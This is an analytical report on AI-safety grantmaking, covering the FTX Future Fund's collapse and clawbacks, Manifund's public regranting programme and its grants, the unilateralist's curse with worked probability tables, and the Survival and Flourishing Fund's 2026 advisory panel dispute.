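A bankruptcy estate collects what is left of a company for its creditors, and it can sue to recover some payments the company made before it failed, known as clawbacks. Gifts are vulnerable because the company got nothing of similar value in return, so a charity may have to repay a donation even if it knew nothing about the fraud.

FTX's lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team of a court-appointed examiner's findings in 2024. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. This did little to reassure the many people with grants under $50,000 who had already received letters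 demanding the money, because nobody outside knew what size of donation the lawyers considered too small to pursue.

More than a third of the $70 million came from the British and American arms of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They paid back $26,786,503, which according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Much of it was probably not regranted money, because staff had chosen the fund's grant of about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. A commenter on Habryka's *Quick takes* noted that in the court papers on this settlement, the estate considered it uneconomical to sue many smaller "re-grantees", meaning groups to which Effective Ventures had passed money on, not the Future Fund's regrantors.

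Other settlements were more lenient. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and had already sent it on to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less their costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024 out of its own unrestricted funds, and in return the estate gave up any claim against the charities that had spent the money. The estate also looked into larger gifts in AI safety. In October 2023 it asked the court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* describes.

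For most grantees the threat ended in November 2024, when the estate's two years to file claims ran out. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* lists two exceptions: grantees whom the estate had already sued, and those who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Grantees outside the United States may have to wait longer, and one in New Zealand planned to allow six years before feeling certain. Another small grantee, now apparently safe, donated the whole grant to charities that help the world's poorest people. By then a court had approved a plan to repay FTX's customers in full, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024).

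### One donor behind a hundred regrantors

The collapse hit grants made through all three of the fund's routes, whoever had chosen them. A committee spending Bankman-Fried's money would have left the same unpaid promises and the same claims. The source of the money failed, and adding regrantors does not diversify that source. A researcher with grants from three Future Fund regrantors might have felt well protected, but all three grants would have stopped on the same day.

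The regrantors could only recommend grants, so their unspent budgets disappeared with the fund. If an independent charity had been given the budgets in advance, the money might have survived the first week, but FTX's bankruptcy estate could then have claimed it, as it did with the money at Effective Ventures. The only protection against this is to have several unrelated donors, which a central grantmaker needs as much as a regranting programme does.

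Regranting affected who bore the loss. Of the fund's 119 grants below $50,000, 110 came through regrantors, and many of these paid for one person's salary or studies. An organization can draw on reserves and hire a lawyer, but a student who has already spent the grant on rent cannot. However, small grants were the least attractive to sue over, and work funded by a three-month grant paid in the spring was finished before FTX collapsed in November.

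The programme stopped before it could show how good the regrantors' judgement was. Manifund nonetheless cites the staff's favourable view in June when explaining why it adopted the regranting model.

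## Manifund's regranting programme and public marketplace since 2023

Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Manifold set up a charity in 2022 so that its traders could donate their winnings, and the Future Fund gave that charity its first $500,000. In early 2023 Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg built a website for the charity to test impact certificates. They were waiting for the first projects to finish when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether they would run a regranting programme like the Future Fund's, and introduced them to a donor. The donor, whom Manifund refers to only as "D", wanted to provide about $1.5 million for regrantors that year.

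Manifund dropped the Future Fund's secrecy by naming its regrantors and publishing every grant's recipient, size and purpose, along with the regrantor's reasons. It also chose not to pay its first regrantors. According to a reply under Manifund's launch announcement, Chen suspected that the Future Fund had created bad incentives by paying its regrantors.

### From proposal to payment

Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation between a regrantor and a possible recipient. Anyone can also post a proposal on the website and wait for offers from regrantors or the public.

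Gavin Leech, who had co-written a survey of AI safety research in 2023, posted a public proposal on Manifund to fund a 2024 edition. He asked for at least $8,000 and at most $17,000, with the larger sum also covering a polished report for policymakers. Anyone can comment on a proposal, and regrantors often question the applicant in the comments before they offer money. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ryan Kidd of MATS, gave a total of $9,000, which covered the basic version. Manifund requires regrantors to explain each grant publicly. Its staff then check the grant, and if they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account and can be withdrawn.

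Chen mentioned Leech's proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy saw it, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund, bringing the total to $26,000, well above the maximum Leech had requested. Leech published the survey in December 2024 without the policy report, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, and kept the spare money for the 2025 edition.

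Richardson picked this as one of three favourite regrants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review written soon after joining Manifund. But the new survey got about half as many upvotes as the original on the forum LessWrong, and Nanda was less convinced that it had been a particularly good grant. In 2026 Manifund wrote that the regrant had led Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to "fund the rest", but on Richardson's figures, Coefficient Giving provided less than a fifth of the total.

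### What the approval check can block

Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, although it expects to defer to its regrantors often. It generally refuses to fund political campaigns or lobbying, because American law restricts charities' political activity. Companies can receive money once Manifund has looked into them. Regrantors may fund projects that they advise or work on, but Manifund holds those grants to a stricter standard and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries.

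The publicity rule also excludes sensitive projects. Manifund has no private track, so it advises people with such projects to apply to other funders. It used to suggest the LTFF, SFF and Open Philanthropy, but the LTFF has since closed.

### The costs of applying in public

Some projects are safe to publish but awkward for the applicant. After the 2023 launch, one commenter thought that a proposal involving medical expenses should be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that publicity affects people with rare names more, because a funding request could appear in searches for their name for years, whereas a search for John Smith turns up thousands of people. This could deter good applicants for reasons unrelated to their projects. Chen wanted almost everything to be public, and gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year. As of November 2026, everything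 on the platform is still public.

People submitted 150 projects to Manifund's open call in 2023, and about 40 individual donors gave these projects $95,000 in total. Manifund complained that screening proposals took constant effort, and that many didn't look impactful or suited to the site. Regrantors mostly preferred projects that they had started or found themselves. Chen was an exception, and spent half of a $50,000 budget on projects from the open call.

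In return, applicants can discuss their proposals with regrantors and sometimes attract interest from other funders. Brian Wang, who wanted to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, called it "a breath of fresh air" to discuss a proposal with a regrantor in real time. MATS heard from a potential funder who had seen its page. Other funders can also read why a regrantor liked a project, which probably matters most for new, little-known groups.

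However, regrantors have to explain publicly the grants they make but not the ones they decide against, so other funders learn much more about a project's attractions than about its flaws. Some regrantors do post criticism, and Joel Becker made a point of doing so. Some reasons also seem to be missing. Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* lists every regrant but shows no reasons for a $30,000 grant by Lauren Mangla, although it quotes another regrantor's reasons for funding the same project.

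### Budgets and regrantors

| Year | Regrantors | Budget each | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 nominated by D | Up to about $400,000 | $1.4 million from D |
| 2023 | 11 chosen by Manifund | About $50,000 | $400,000, mostly from an SFF grant to Manifund |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised by the launch |
| 2026 (plan if Manifund raised $2 million) | 10 to 15 | $100,000 | To be raised |

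D's nominees were well-credentialed and busy, and Manifund concluded that even a $400,000 budget wasn't enough to make it worthwhile for them to spend much time looking for grants. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was the exception, with nine grants. D's five nominees had more than three times as much money as the 11 people with small budgets, but they started five grants and contributed to 15, while the 11 started 11 and contributed to 41.

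Much of D's money still looked likely to go unspent a few weeks before the end of the year. Then Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave recommended so many grants that the money ran out, and Manifund had to refuse two that it would normally have approved. Manifund admitted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all turned up in late December. The regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier, or funded the same ones sooner. In September, before the rush, D had reviewed the programme and thought the grants somewhat better than expected.

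When a regrantor did move quickly, the results could be good. Ethan Perez, who was supervising a group of MATS trainees, told Aschenbrenner, one of D's nominees, that they had run short of computing power. Aschenbrenner gave them $200,000 within days and another $200,000 two months later, after seeing their progress.

The programme was supposed to reward good judgement with bigger budgets. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reported that Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch had already each received another $50,000 for their excellent regrants so far. No project could have produced much after a month, so Manifund was rewarding effort and promising choices. That may be sensible, but it is very different from rewarding regrantors for grants that turned out well.

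Manifund had also hoped that good grants would persuade the public to add to regrantors' budgets, but few people did. Individuals who gave through the site overwhelmingly chose particular projects, and Manifund's pitches to Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants failed. In its first year, the programme therefore had the same weakness as the Future Fund. Sixteen people decided where to give, but one donor supplied more than three quarters of the money.

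### The early grants that Manifund counts as successes

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value. Its leading example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that received its first funding from regrantors. Several of its other examples began with very small sums.

Robert Long, a specialist in AI consciousness, wanted a desk, access to models and a little engineering help from an AI company, but wasn't sure whether to ask. Becker thought this was preposterous and gave Long $7,200 to cover five weeks of his time, so that he could do research rather than apply for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Claude Opus 4.

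Chen gave Neuronpedia $2,500 in July 2023, when it was a game. It is now a set of free tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Also that July, Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who went on to build a widely used interpretability library and now works at the UK AI Security Institute. Bloom was less of a discovery than Long, because he already maintained another popular library and taught on a training programme, and Nanda had strongly recommended him.

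ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, ran on about $35,000 a year until Becker and Hubinger gave it roughly the same amount. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk has since grown from 26,000 subscribers to more than 50,000, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media did. Becker had argued that philanthropists were avoiding China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked the expertise to judge such work. Richardson considered this funding gap a good reason for a regrant.

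These four grants totalled about $73,000. Manifund's other two examples totalled $525,000 and owe less to regrantors finding something that others had missed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, received $335,000 in late 2023, after Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it $2 million. Manifund itself finds this case less exciting. The other $190,000 came from Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and went to the WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions on dangerous biological, chemical and computer-security knowledge. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

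Manifund picked these successes with hindsight. It had asked an AI tool to rank all of its past regrants, then chose six of the top eight for the appeal. Focusing on successes makes sense if a few grants produce most of the value, but the list doesn't show how many similar grants failed. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the regrants. Long's case is persuasive because Long might not have asked anyone for money, whereas other people already knew about Bloom and Apollo.

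### The grants that fitted poorly

Richardson's review also discusses three regrants that Manifund thought were poor uses of the programme, though not necessarily bad grants. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, to test a new benchmark. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication of the Center for AI Safety. Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization working on AI risk management.

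The Epoch grant passed Manifund's check, but its public proposal contained very little information, which exposed a weakness in Manifund's transparency. Epoch wanted to keep the benchmark confidential. Outsiders could not tell who would own it, and Richardson worried that it might speed up AI progress, since AI companies can use good benchmarks to train their models.

Hendrycks's grant to AI Frontiers was criticized because it funded a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. A donor who admires the Center can give to it directly, while a donor who gives Hendrycks a budget presumably wants help finding other projects. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only two weeks old and suggested the WMDP grant as a fairer test, because it was similar and had a longer record. Manifund now celebrates the WMDP grant, which by Hendrycks's account resembles the one it had criticized.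 Those positions are compatible, since a regrantor's own project can succeed, but such a success is weak evidence that regrantors find good projects donors would otherwise miss.

SaferAI was growing quickly, perhaps too quickly for its inexperienced managers, and it already had several funders. Gleave defended the grant, pointing out that SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and that few other policy groups had gained influence in the EU.

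Chen noticed that each of these grants was worth $100,000 or more, went to an established organization, and came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Chen didn't want to turn this into a rule, because a good organization with plenty of money may still make better use of the next dollar than a new one, and busy people are often busy because they are competent.

Chen also recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, which everyone considered obviously good without being sure they should be the one to pay. Splitting a budget among regrantors can apparently lead them to wait for one another to pay, as funders do on a larger scale.

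### Where the money went in the 2025 cycle

By mid-2026 Manifund had recorded 331 regrants, totalling $5.1 million, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million of this in 2023 and $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. That leaves roughly $1.2 million for the 15 months in between. The three poor fits seem to date from those months and would account for almost half of that $1.2 million.

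In its announcement for 2025, Manifund described regrantors as seeding early-stage projects with $5,000 to $50,000. It was less interested in grants to organizations that had raised more than $1 million, because large funders should already know about them. The cycle's 146 grants only partly match this description. The median grant was about $6,500. The 82 grants below $10,000 made up 13% of the money, while ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43%.

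The five largest recipients also took about 43%, though not all of it in large grants:

| Recipient | Total | Regrantors | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Research on the transition to superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Early-stage AI safety research in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | The forum LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven |
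| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Bringing new people into AI safety research |
| A feature film | $100,000 | 2 | A cautionary tale about humans gradually losing power to AI |

Only Lyptus and the film look like new ventures, and together they received $250,000. Forethought, Lightcone and Apart were already running and received $615,000, nearly a third of the cycle's money. Regrantors who supported them mostly argued that the work was good and underfunded. Two of Lightcone's four supporters wrote that it struggled to get money from the usual funders. Apart was about to run out of money in June 2025, and Richard Ngo gave it $100,000. These may well be good grants, but they are closer to filling gaps left by central grantmakers than to discovering unknown projects.

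Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what was left in the budget. Hobbhahn acknowledged having originally wanted to fund individuals who study scheming by AI models. The grant may show that specialists quickly run out of ideas for what to fund in their field, or Hobbhahn may simply have thought that Lightcone was better.

Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus is a better example of how regranting is supposed to work. Becker had found in 2023 that contacts produced few good leads, but Becker's confidence in Lyptus relied heavily on colleagues' opinions of the team. The grant was large and came from one regrantor, which are two of Chen's warning signs.

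Some of the smaller grants were seed money, such as $12,000 for a new exchange programme on AI governance in China and $5,000 for a new nonprofit called Evitable. Many others paid for a flight, a conference poster or a few months of someone's time. Kidd made 38 grants worth about $215,000, including $600 to help a researcher present a poster in Tokyo.

Manifund has no formal restriction on causes, and its regrantors have funded videos about free speech in Britain ($8,000), a YouTube channel on progress studies ($20,000) and a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep (about $1,150). These grants are small, but donors who give specifically for AI safety might want to know about them.

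Fewer people decided where the money went than the list of regrantors suggests. Nanda, Becker, Kidd and Leech gave about 60% of it. Three of the ten people whom Manifund announced as regrantors in 2025 (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) made none of the 146 grants. Regrantors did not rush to give money at the end of the cycle, as they had at the end of 2023. They gave about 13% of the money in the last of the cycle's five quarters.

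The programme tends to circulate money and influence within one network. Regrantors had funded projects connected with Leech, Perez and Hobbhahn before the three became regrantors. Chen, Nanda and Kidd each gave $5,000 to the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, which includes another regrantor, Thomas Larsen. Manifund wants more of its successful grantees to become regrantors, because founders often judge other founders well and know many promising people. But existing regrantors probably know many of the same people.

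### The 2026 appeal and the move beyond regranting

For 2026 Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more, keeping about $1 million for other uses. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* later named 34 candidates, who would each get $50,000 if the appeal reached $2 million. Each would get half the starting budget in the original plan, but there would be at least twice as many regrantors. The change makes sense if regrantors use up their best ideas quickly, although Becker found $50,000 too little for the kind of opportunity that contacts might suggest.

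The amount the appeal raised is unclear. The first $2 million was still hypothetical in the list of candidates, and the November 2026 edition of Manifund's funder bulletin contains no figure for the total. Some regrantors were still spending money they already had. Nanda's page, for example, showed a balance of $69,225 late in the year.

Manifund also began inviting self-funded regrantors, who can make loans and investments as well as grants and then give away the proceeds. JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon Labs, and lent $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch, amounts that few regrantors could match. Seldon Labs, which runs a programme for AI security start-ups, took the money as a SAFE, an agreement that gives the investor shares at a later date.

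Money that is invested may be returned and used for good again, and a loan can be more useful than a grant to an organization that is only short of cash for a few months. But lending brings its own conflicts of interest. In 2023 Manifund lent $300,000 each to Lightcone and to AltX, the trading firm of Abramovitch, who was then a Manifund regrantor. Manifund reports a good return on both loans. It also invested about $40,000 from regrantors' budgets in Lantern Bioworks, a company that hoped to prevent tooth decay with modified bacteria.

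Abramovitch now leads the Falcon Fund, which Manifund launched in April 2026 to make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 for animal welfare, particularly where it overlaps with AI. Possible projects include tests of how AI models treat animals, and text about animal welfare for companies to include in the documents that guide their models' behaviour. Abramovitch chooses the grants alone, takes no salary and aims to decide within a week. In effect, this is regranting with one regrantor, so donors rely on a single person's judgement and nobody else is there to notice what Abramovitch misses.

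Manifund wanted to raise $2 million for the Falcon Fund by mid-May. By late September the fund had made five grants worth $140,000 and was inviting proposals for another $500,000. According to Manifund's bulletin, donors had contributed $272,000 through the fund's page by 1 November, including $163,000 in completed donations to three projects. The bulletin doesn't give the fund's total income, so the fund may have raised more elsewhere.

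Much of the money passing through Manifund now comes from outside its regranting programme. AISTOF's account on the site gave $1.75 million in 2025, about 30% of Manifund's total for the year, and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026, about 39%. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes several related ventures, including an incubator for software start-ups and the grantmaking.ai round, whose organizers recruited three Manifund regrantors as the first reviewers. Manifund also helped Leo Gao with the logistics of a personal microgrants programme.

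Manifund runs all of this with a staff of about two. Regranting needs few employees because volunteers choose the grants, but someone still has to screen proposals, approve grants, send payments and raise money. Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a funding application written after the first year, set a goal of moving between $10 million and $100 million in 2024 and hiring up to three more people. Manifund expects to move $8 million in 2026, which is still below the bottom of that range.

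## When many people can each fund a harmful project

Suppose five regrantors look at a project that would do more harm than good. Four see the problem and decline, but the fifth overestimates its value and funds it, so the project goes ahead just as if all five had approved. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, so harmful actions happen too often.

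One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done this and hadn't, but his one release was enough for rabbits to ruin large areas of farmland. Honest mistakes in both directions are enough to cause the curse, without selfishness or a general tendency towards optimism, as long as one person can go ahead no matter how many others decide against it.

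### The arithmetic of acting alone

In the model, a project has a true value V, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N grantors estimates V with an independent random error that averages zero, and funds the project if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, one grantor funds a harmful project with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

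If a project is worth −1 and grantors' errors in estimating its value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each grantor has a 16% chance of overestimating it by more than 1 and funding it. The chance that at least one grantor funds it is 58% with five grantors and 97% with twenty.

Having more grantors also makes good projects more likely to be funded. A single grantor has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a project worth +1, but the chance that all five reject it is only about 1 in 10,000. The table applies the model to several ways of deciding.

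| Who has to approve | Chance of funding a −1 project | Chance of funding a +1 project |
|---|---|---|
| One grantor, with no others involved | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two of five | 18% | 99.7% |
| Any three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |
| Any one of five, plus a central reviewer whose own estimate is positive | 9% | 84% |
| Any one of five, unless a central reviewer's estimate is below −1 | 29% | 98% |

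Requiring two approvals removes most of the added danger and blocks almost no good projects. Requiring all five blocks 58% of the good projects, because the most pessimistic grantor then decides. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Five independent grantors fund 16 percentage points more of the good (+1) projects than one grantor does, but 42 points more of the equally harmful (−1) projects. Leaving aside the cost of the grants, five grantors are better than one only if good projects are more than about 2.6 times as common as harmful ones.

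### How well grants fit the model

The model assumes that grantors make independent mistakes, but regrantors who read the same forums and consult the same experts will make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of the five grantors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone funds the −1 project falls from 58% to 41%. With twenty grantors, it falls from 97% to 65%. But correlation also makes a second opinion less useful. Requiring approval from two of the five grantors only halves the risk, from 41% to 21%.

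Most regrantors also never see most projects. If each of the five has a 30% chance of seeing the −1 project, the chance that one of them funds it is only 22%. But a rejected applicant can keep asking other funders, and funders are making that easier. Manifund shows every proposal to all its regrantors, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF. This helps overlooked projects find a supporter, but it also helps some projects that other funders were right to reject.

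A harmful project usually faces obstacles other than funding. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) describes a researcher whose software identifies a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch such dangers. Early research grants are often similar. The recipient still has to get results and usually has to raise more money, and other people can object along the way. But these later checks help little if the result is dangerous information that the recipient can post online.

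Most small grants couldn't do much harm. The worst likely outcome of Ryan Kidd's $600 poster grant, for example, was that the money would be wasted. Grants can also end, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can reverse what they have done.

In the model, the most harmful projects are the easiest to recognize, because it assumes that grantors can judge them as precisely as mildly harmful ones. A group of five grantors would fund a project worth −3 only 0.7% of the time. But if their errors are also three times as large, the chance goes back up to 58%. Armstrong expects the curse to be worse for tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), because there is little data about them and people who rely on different theories will reach very different conclusions.

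Central grantmaking has this problem too. Manifund profiles 13 AI safety funders, and in principle any of them could pay for a project that the other 12 consider harmful. Regranting increases the number of people who could do this.

### Which AI safety grants could do harm

Perhaps the most familiar worry is capabilities spillover, where work meant to make AI safer also helps companies build more powerful systems. Richardson had this concern about the confidential benchmark that Leopold Aschenbrenner paid Epoch AI to test. Funders don't all agree that faster progress is harmful. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, supports AI safety research alongside a broader programme that partly aims to accelerate AI capabilities. Two funders may therefore agree about what a grant will achieve but disagree about whether it is harmful, and sharing evidence about its effects won't settle that disagreement.

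Some research produces dangerous information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. AI safety researchers can face similar choices when they study how to misuse a model or bypass its safeguards. A benchmark like WMDP, which Dan Hendrycks funded through Manifund, has to test for hazardous knowledge without teaching it.

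Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. The scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. These safeguards are reasonable for ordinary research, but they aren't designed for a small chance of a disaster. A regrantor who asks a few friends in the same field about a risky project would have much the same problem.

Advocacy can discredit other people who work on the same issue. If one group's campaign alienates legislators or seems to excuse violence, more careful groups may lose influence too. Unlike a failed research project, a damaging campaign can spread quickly, and its funders may share the blame.

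SFF faced a related problem in October 2026. Three days after announcing its recommendations, it publicly withdrew the one for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". But Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, a fast grant that one person can approve before the main round, so the withdrawal stopped only the rest of the money.

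This case and the Epoch grant are disputes about risk and values, and neither involves demonstrated harm from the funded work. Harm could be hard to trace, since a safety technique might contribute to an AI company's product without anyone outside knowing, and funders have good reasons to keep the most sensitive grants private. A lack of well-known cases would therefore be only weak evidence that such grants are safe.

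### Second opinions, shared rejections and vetoes

The table makes a second approver look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes every grantor sees every project. If each of the five grantors has a 30% chance of seeing a +1 project, the chance that someone funds it is 77%. If two of them have to discover and approve it independently, that falls to 37%. The rule works much better if the regrantor who finds a project shows it to a colleague, ideally someone from a different network who is less likely to share the same mistakes. This might take a day or two, which is worthwhile for a risky grant but unnecessary for something like a conference poster.

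Grantors can also tell each other what they have rejected. Suppose that half of all projects are worth +1 and half are worth −1. A grantor with a positive estimate can be 84% confident that a project is good. If the grantor learns that an equally competent grantor judged it harmful, this confidence falls to 50%, and a second such judgment lowers it to 16%.

Sharing rejections only works if funders also share their reasons, which the Long-Term Future Fund often did not do. A rejection is not evidence of harm if the funder ran out of money or doesn't cover the topic. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one funder rejects a project, a second follows, and a third treats these as two independent judgements, a single error may be enough to keep the project from being funded.

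Bostrom and colleagues show that grantors can reduce the curse without communicating. A grantor's decision matters only when nobody else funds the project, so the grantor should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has declined. This means setting a higher bar. In their example, the best bar is an estimated value of 0.54 for two grantors and 1 for four. With four grantors using that bar, the −1 project gets funded 9% of the time instead of 50%, and the +1 project still gets funded 94% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't afflict independent agents as such, because people who understand their own fallibility will act more cautiously.

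A higher bar protects the group only if most of its members use it, and each of them needs a rough idea of how many others could act. The example also assumes that projects are worth nothing on average and that half are harmful. If few AI safety projects are harmful, regrantors should raise their bar much less. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule, which is to act only if a majority of those who could act would probably approve. But a regrantor who always followed that rule would turn down the projects that only they appreciate, and funding those projects is a large part of the reason for giving them a budget.

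Public comment, as on Manifund, lets outsiders point out problems that the regrantor missed. It is least useful when the risk is dangerous information, because explaining the project might reveal that information. Commenters also need time to respond before the money goes out, and one of Manifund's main attractions is that it can fund projects quickly.

A central veto, which the Future Fund had and Manifund has, can block harmful grants even when regrantors don't show restraint. Its effect depends on the reviewer's standard. In the table, a reviewer who refuses everything they wouldn't have funded themselves approves 84% of the +1 projects, no more than one grantor would have funded alone. A reviewer who refuses only projects that look clearly harmful approves 98% of them and still halves the chance of funding the −1 project. But the veto applies only to money the reviewer controls, so a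 rejected applicant can seek funding elsewhere.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applies several of these safeguards to its speculators, an earlier version of Lightcone Commons' direct grantors. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 speculators can each approve fast grants alone, typically from a budget of $400,000. SFF expects them to tell the other speculators what they decide, so the others can object if they hear before the payment. It then adjusts each speculator's budget according to how highly their grants are valued in the next funding round.

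This rewards good judgement, but the rules don't mention any extra deduction for harm, so a speculator who backs a harmful project seems to lose no more of their budget than one who backs a useless project, although their reputation may suffer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that individuals chose the grants, rather than a committee reflecting the fund's values. This warning may limit the damage to SFF's reputation, but it doesn't prevent the harm.

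### Good projects that most people would reject

Many advances were started by people whom most of their peers would have overruled. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that more deference would have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission to argue that the historical record does not support their advice.

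Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. They add that a vote of everyone affected, not just the people with access to the documents, might have supported Ellsberg. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good by pushing the other way, in which case removing it would have made things worse. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), adds that humanity may have been lucky, and that the benefits of science might come from one long bet that happened to pay off rather than from many separate successes.

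What grantmakers should do now depends on the explanation. If humanity was lucky, regrantors should become more cautious. If the curse was offsetting a bias towards conformity, they should first ask whether that bias still exists. Karnofsky describes programme officers who favour grants that are easy to justify, which suggests that it does, at least within foundations. Regrantors can offset this bias, which is a reason not to make them justify every unusual grant to a committee.

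The 2013 paper also warns that deference can strengthen groups that are already powerful. This is a concern in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is far larger than any regranting programme. If regrantors defer to the largest funder, they adopt its blind spots. According to *lukeprog's quick takes*, Good Ventures, which supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, said that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Someone in the same discussion argued that such an important funder should be fairly open about what it won't support, so that others can adjust their plans. A regrantor who then funds this work isn't necessarily an example of the curse, because Good Ventures declined the work as a poor fit, which is different from judging it harmful.

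Armstrong thinks that society often benefits when people try things that most others consider worthless. For example, it is good that entrepreneurs start companies, even though most fail. The exceptions are tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where nothing may catch a mistake in time. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of the time, fell into all three categories.

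It would make sense to let regrantors decide ordinary grants alone, but require a second opinion when a project might spread dangerous information, speed up AI development or inflame public debate. Such projects are hard to identify. Advocacy is the hardest case, because people who disagree with a campaign's message can easily conclude that it is harmful.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel

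SFF faced this difficulty in its 2026 funding round. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF's grant processes, can decline to handle a grant, most likely because it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. That year it became stricter about advocacy. It didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

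SFC also set up a panel to advise it on disputed grants. It asked organizations it trusted, often ones working in the same area as the proposed grants, to review 30 to 35 proposals. Each organization could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add comments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine participants: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Their opinions are not binding, and SFC makes the final decision.

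SFC failed to make this clear at first. It told speculators and recommenders that the panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, later took responsibility for the mistake and attributed it to confusion within SFC about the panel's role. In September, Ashkie acknowledged that the round's process had caused uncertainty, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not gone ahead with some of the applications they recommended.

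Oliver Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organizations. He said about 25 groups had been expecting money and that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He also criticized SFF's rule on violence, saying that even a joke in which a fictional character advocated violence could lead to a permanent ban, and that rules like this discouraged legitimate work. Habryka was planning a competing platform at the time, and an AI tool edited the transcript, so the details may not be exact.

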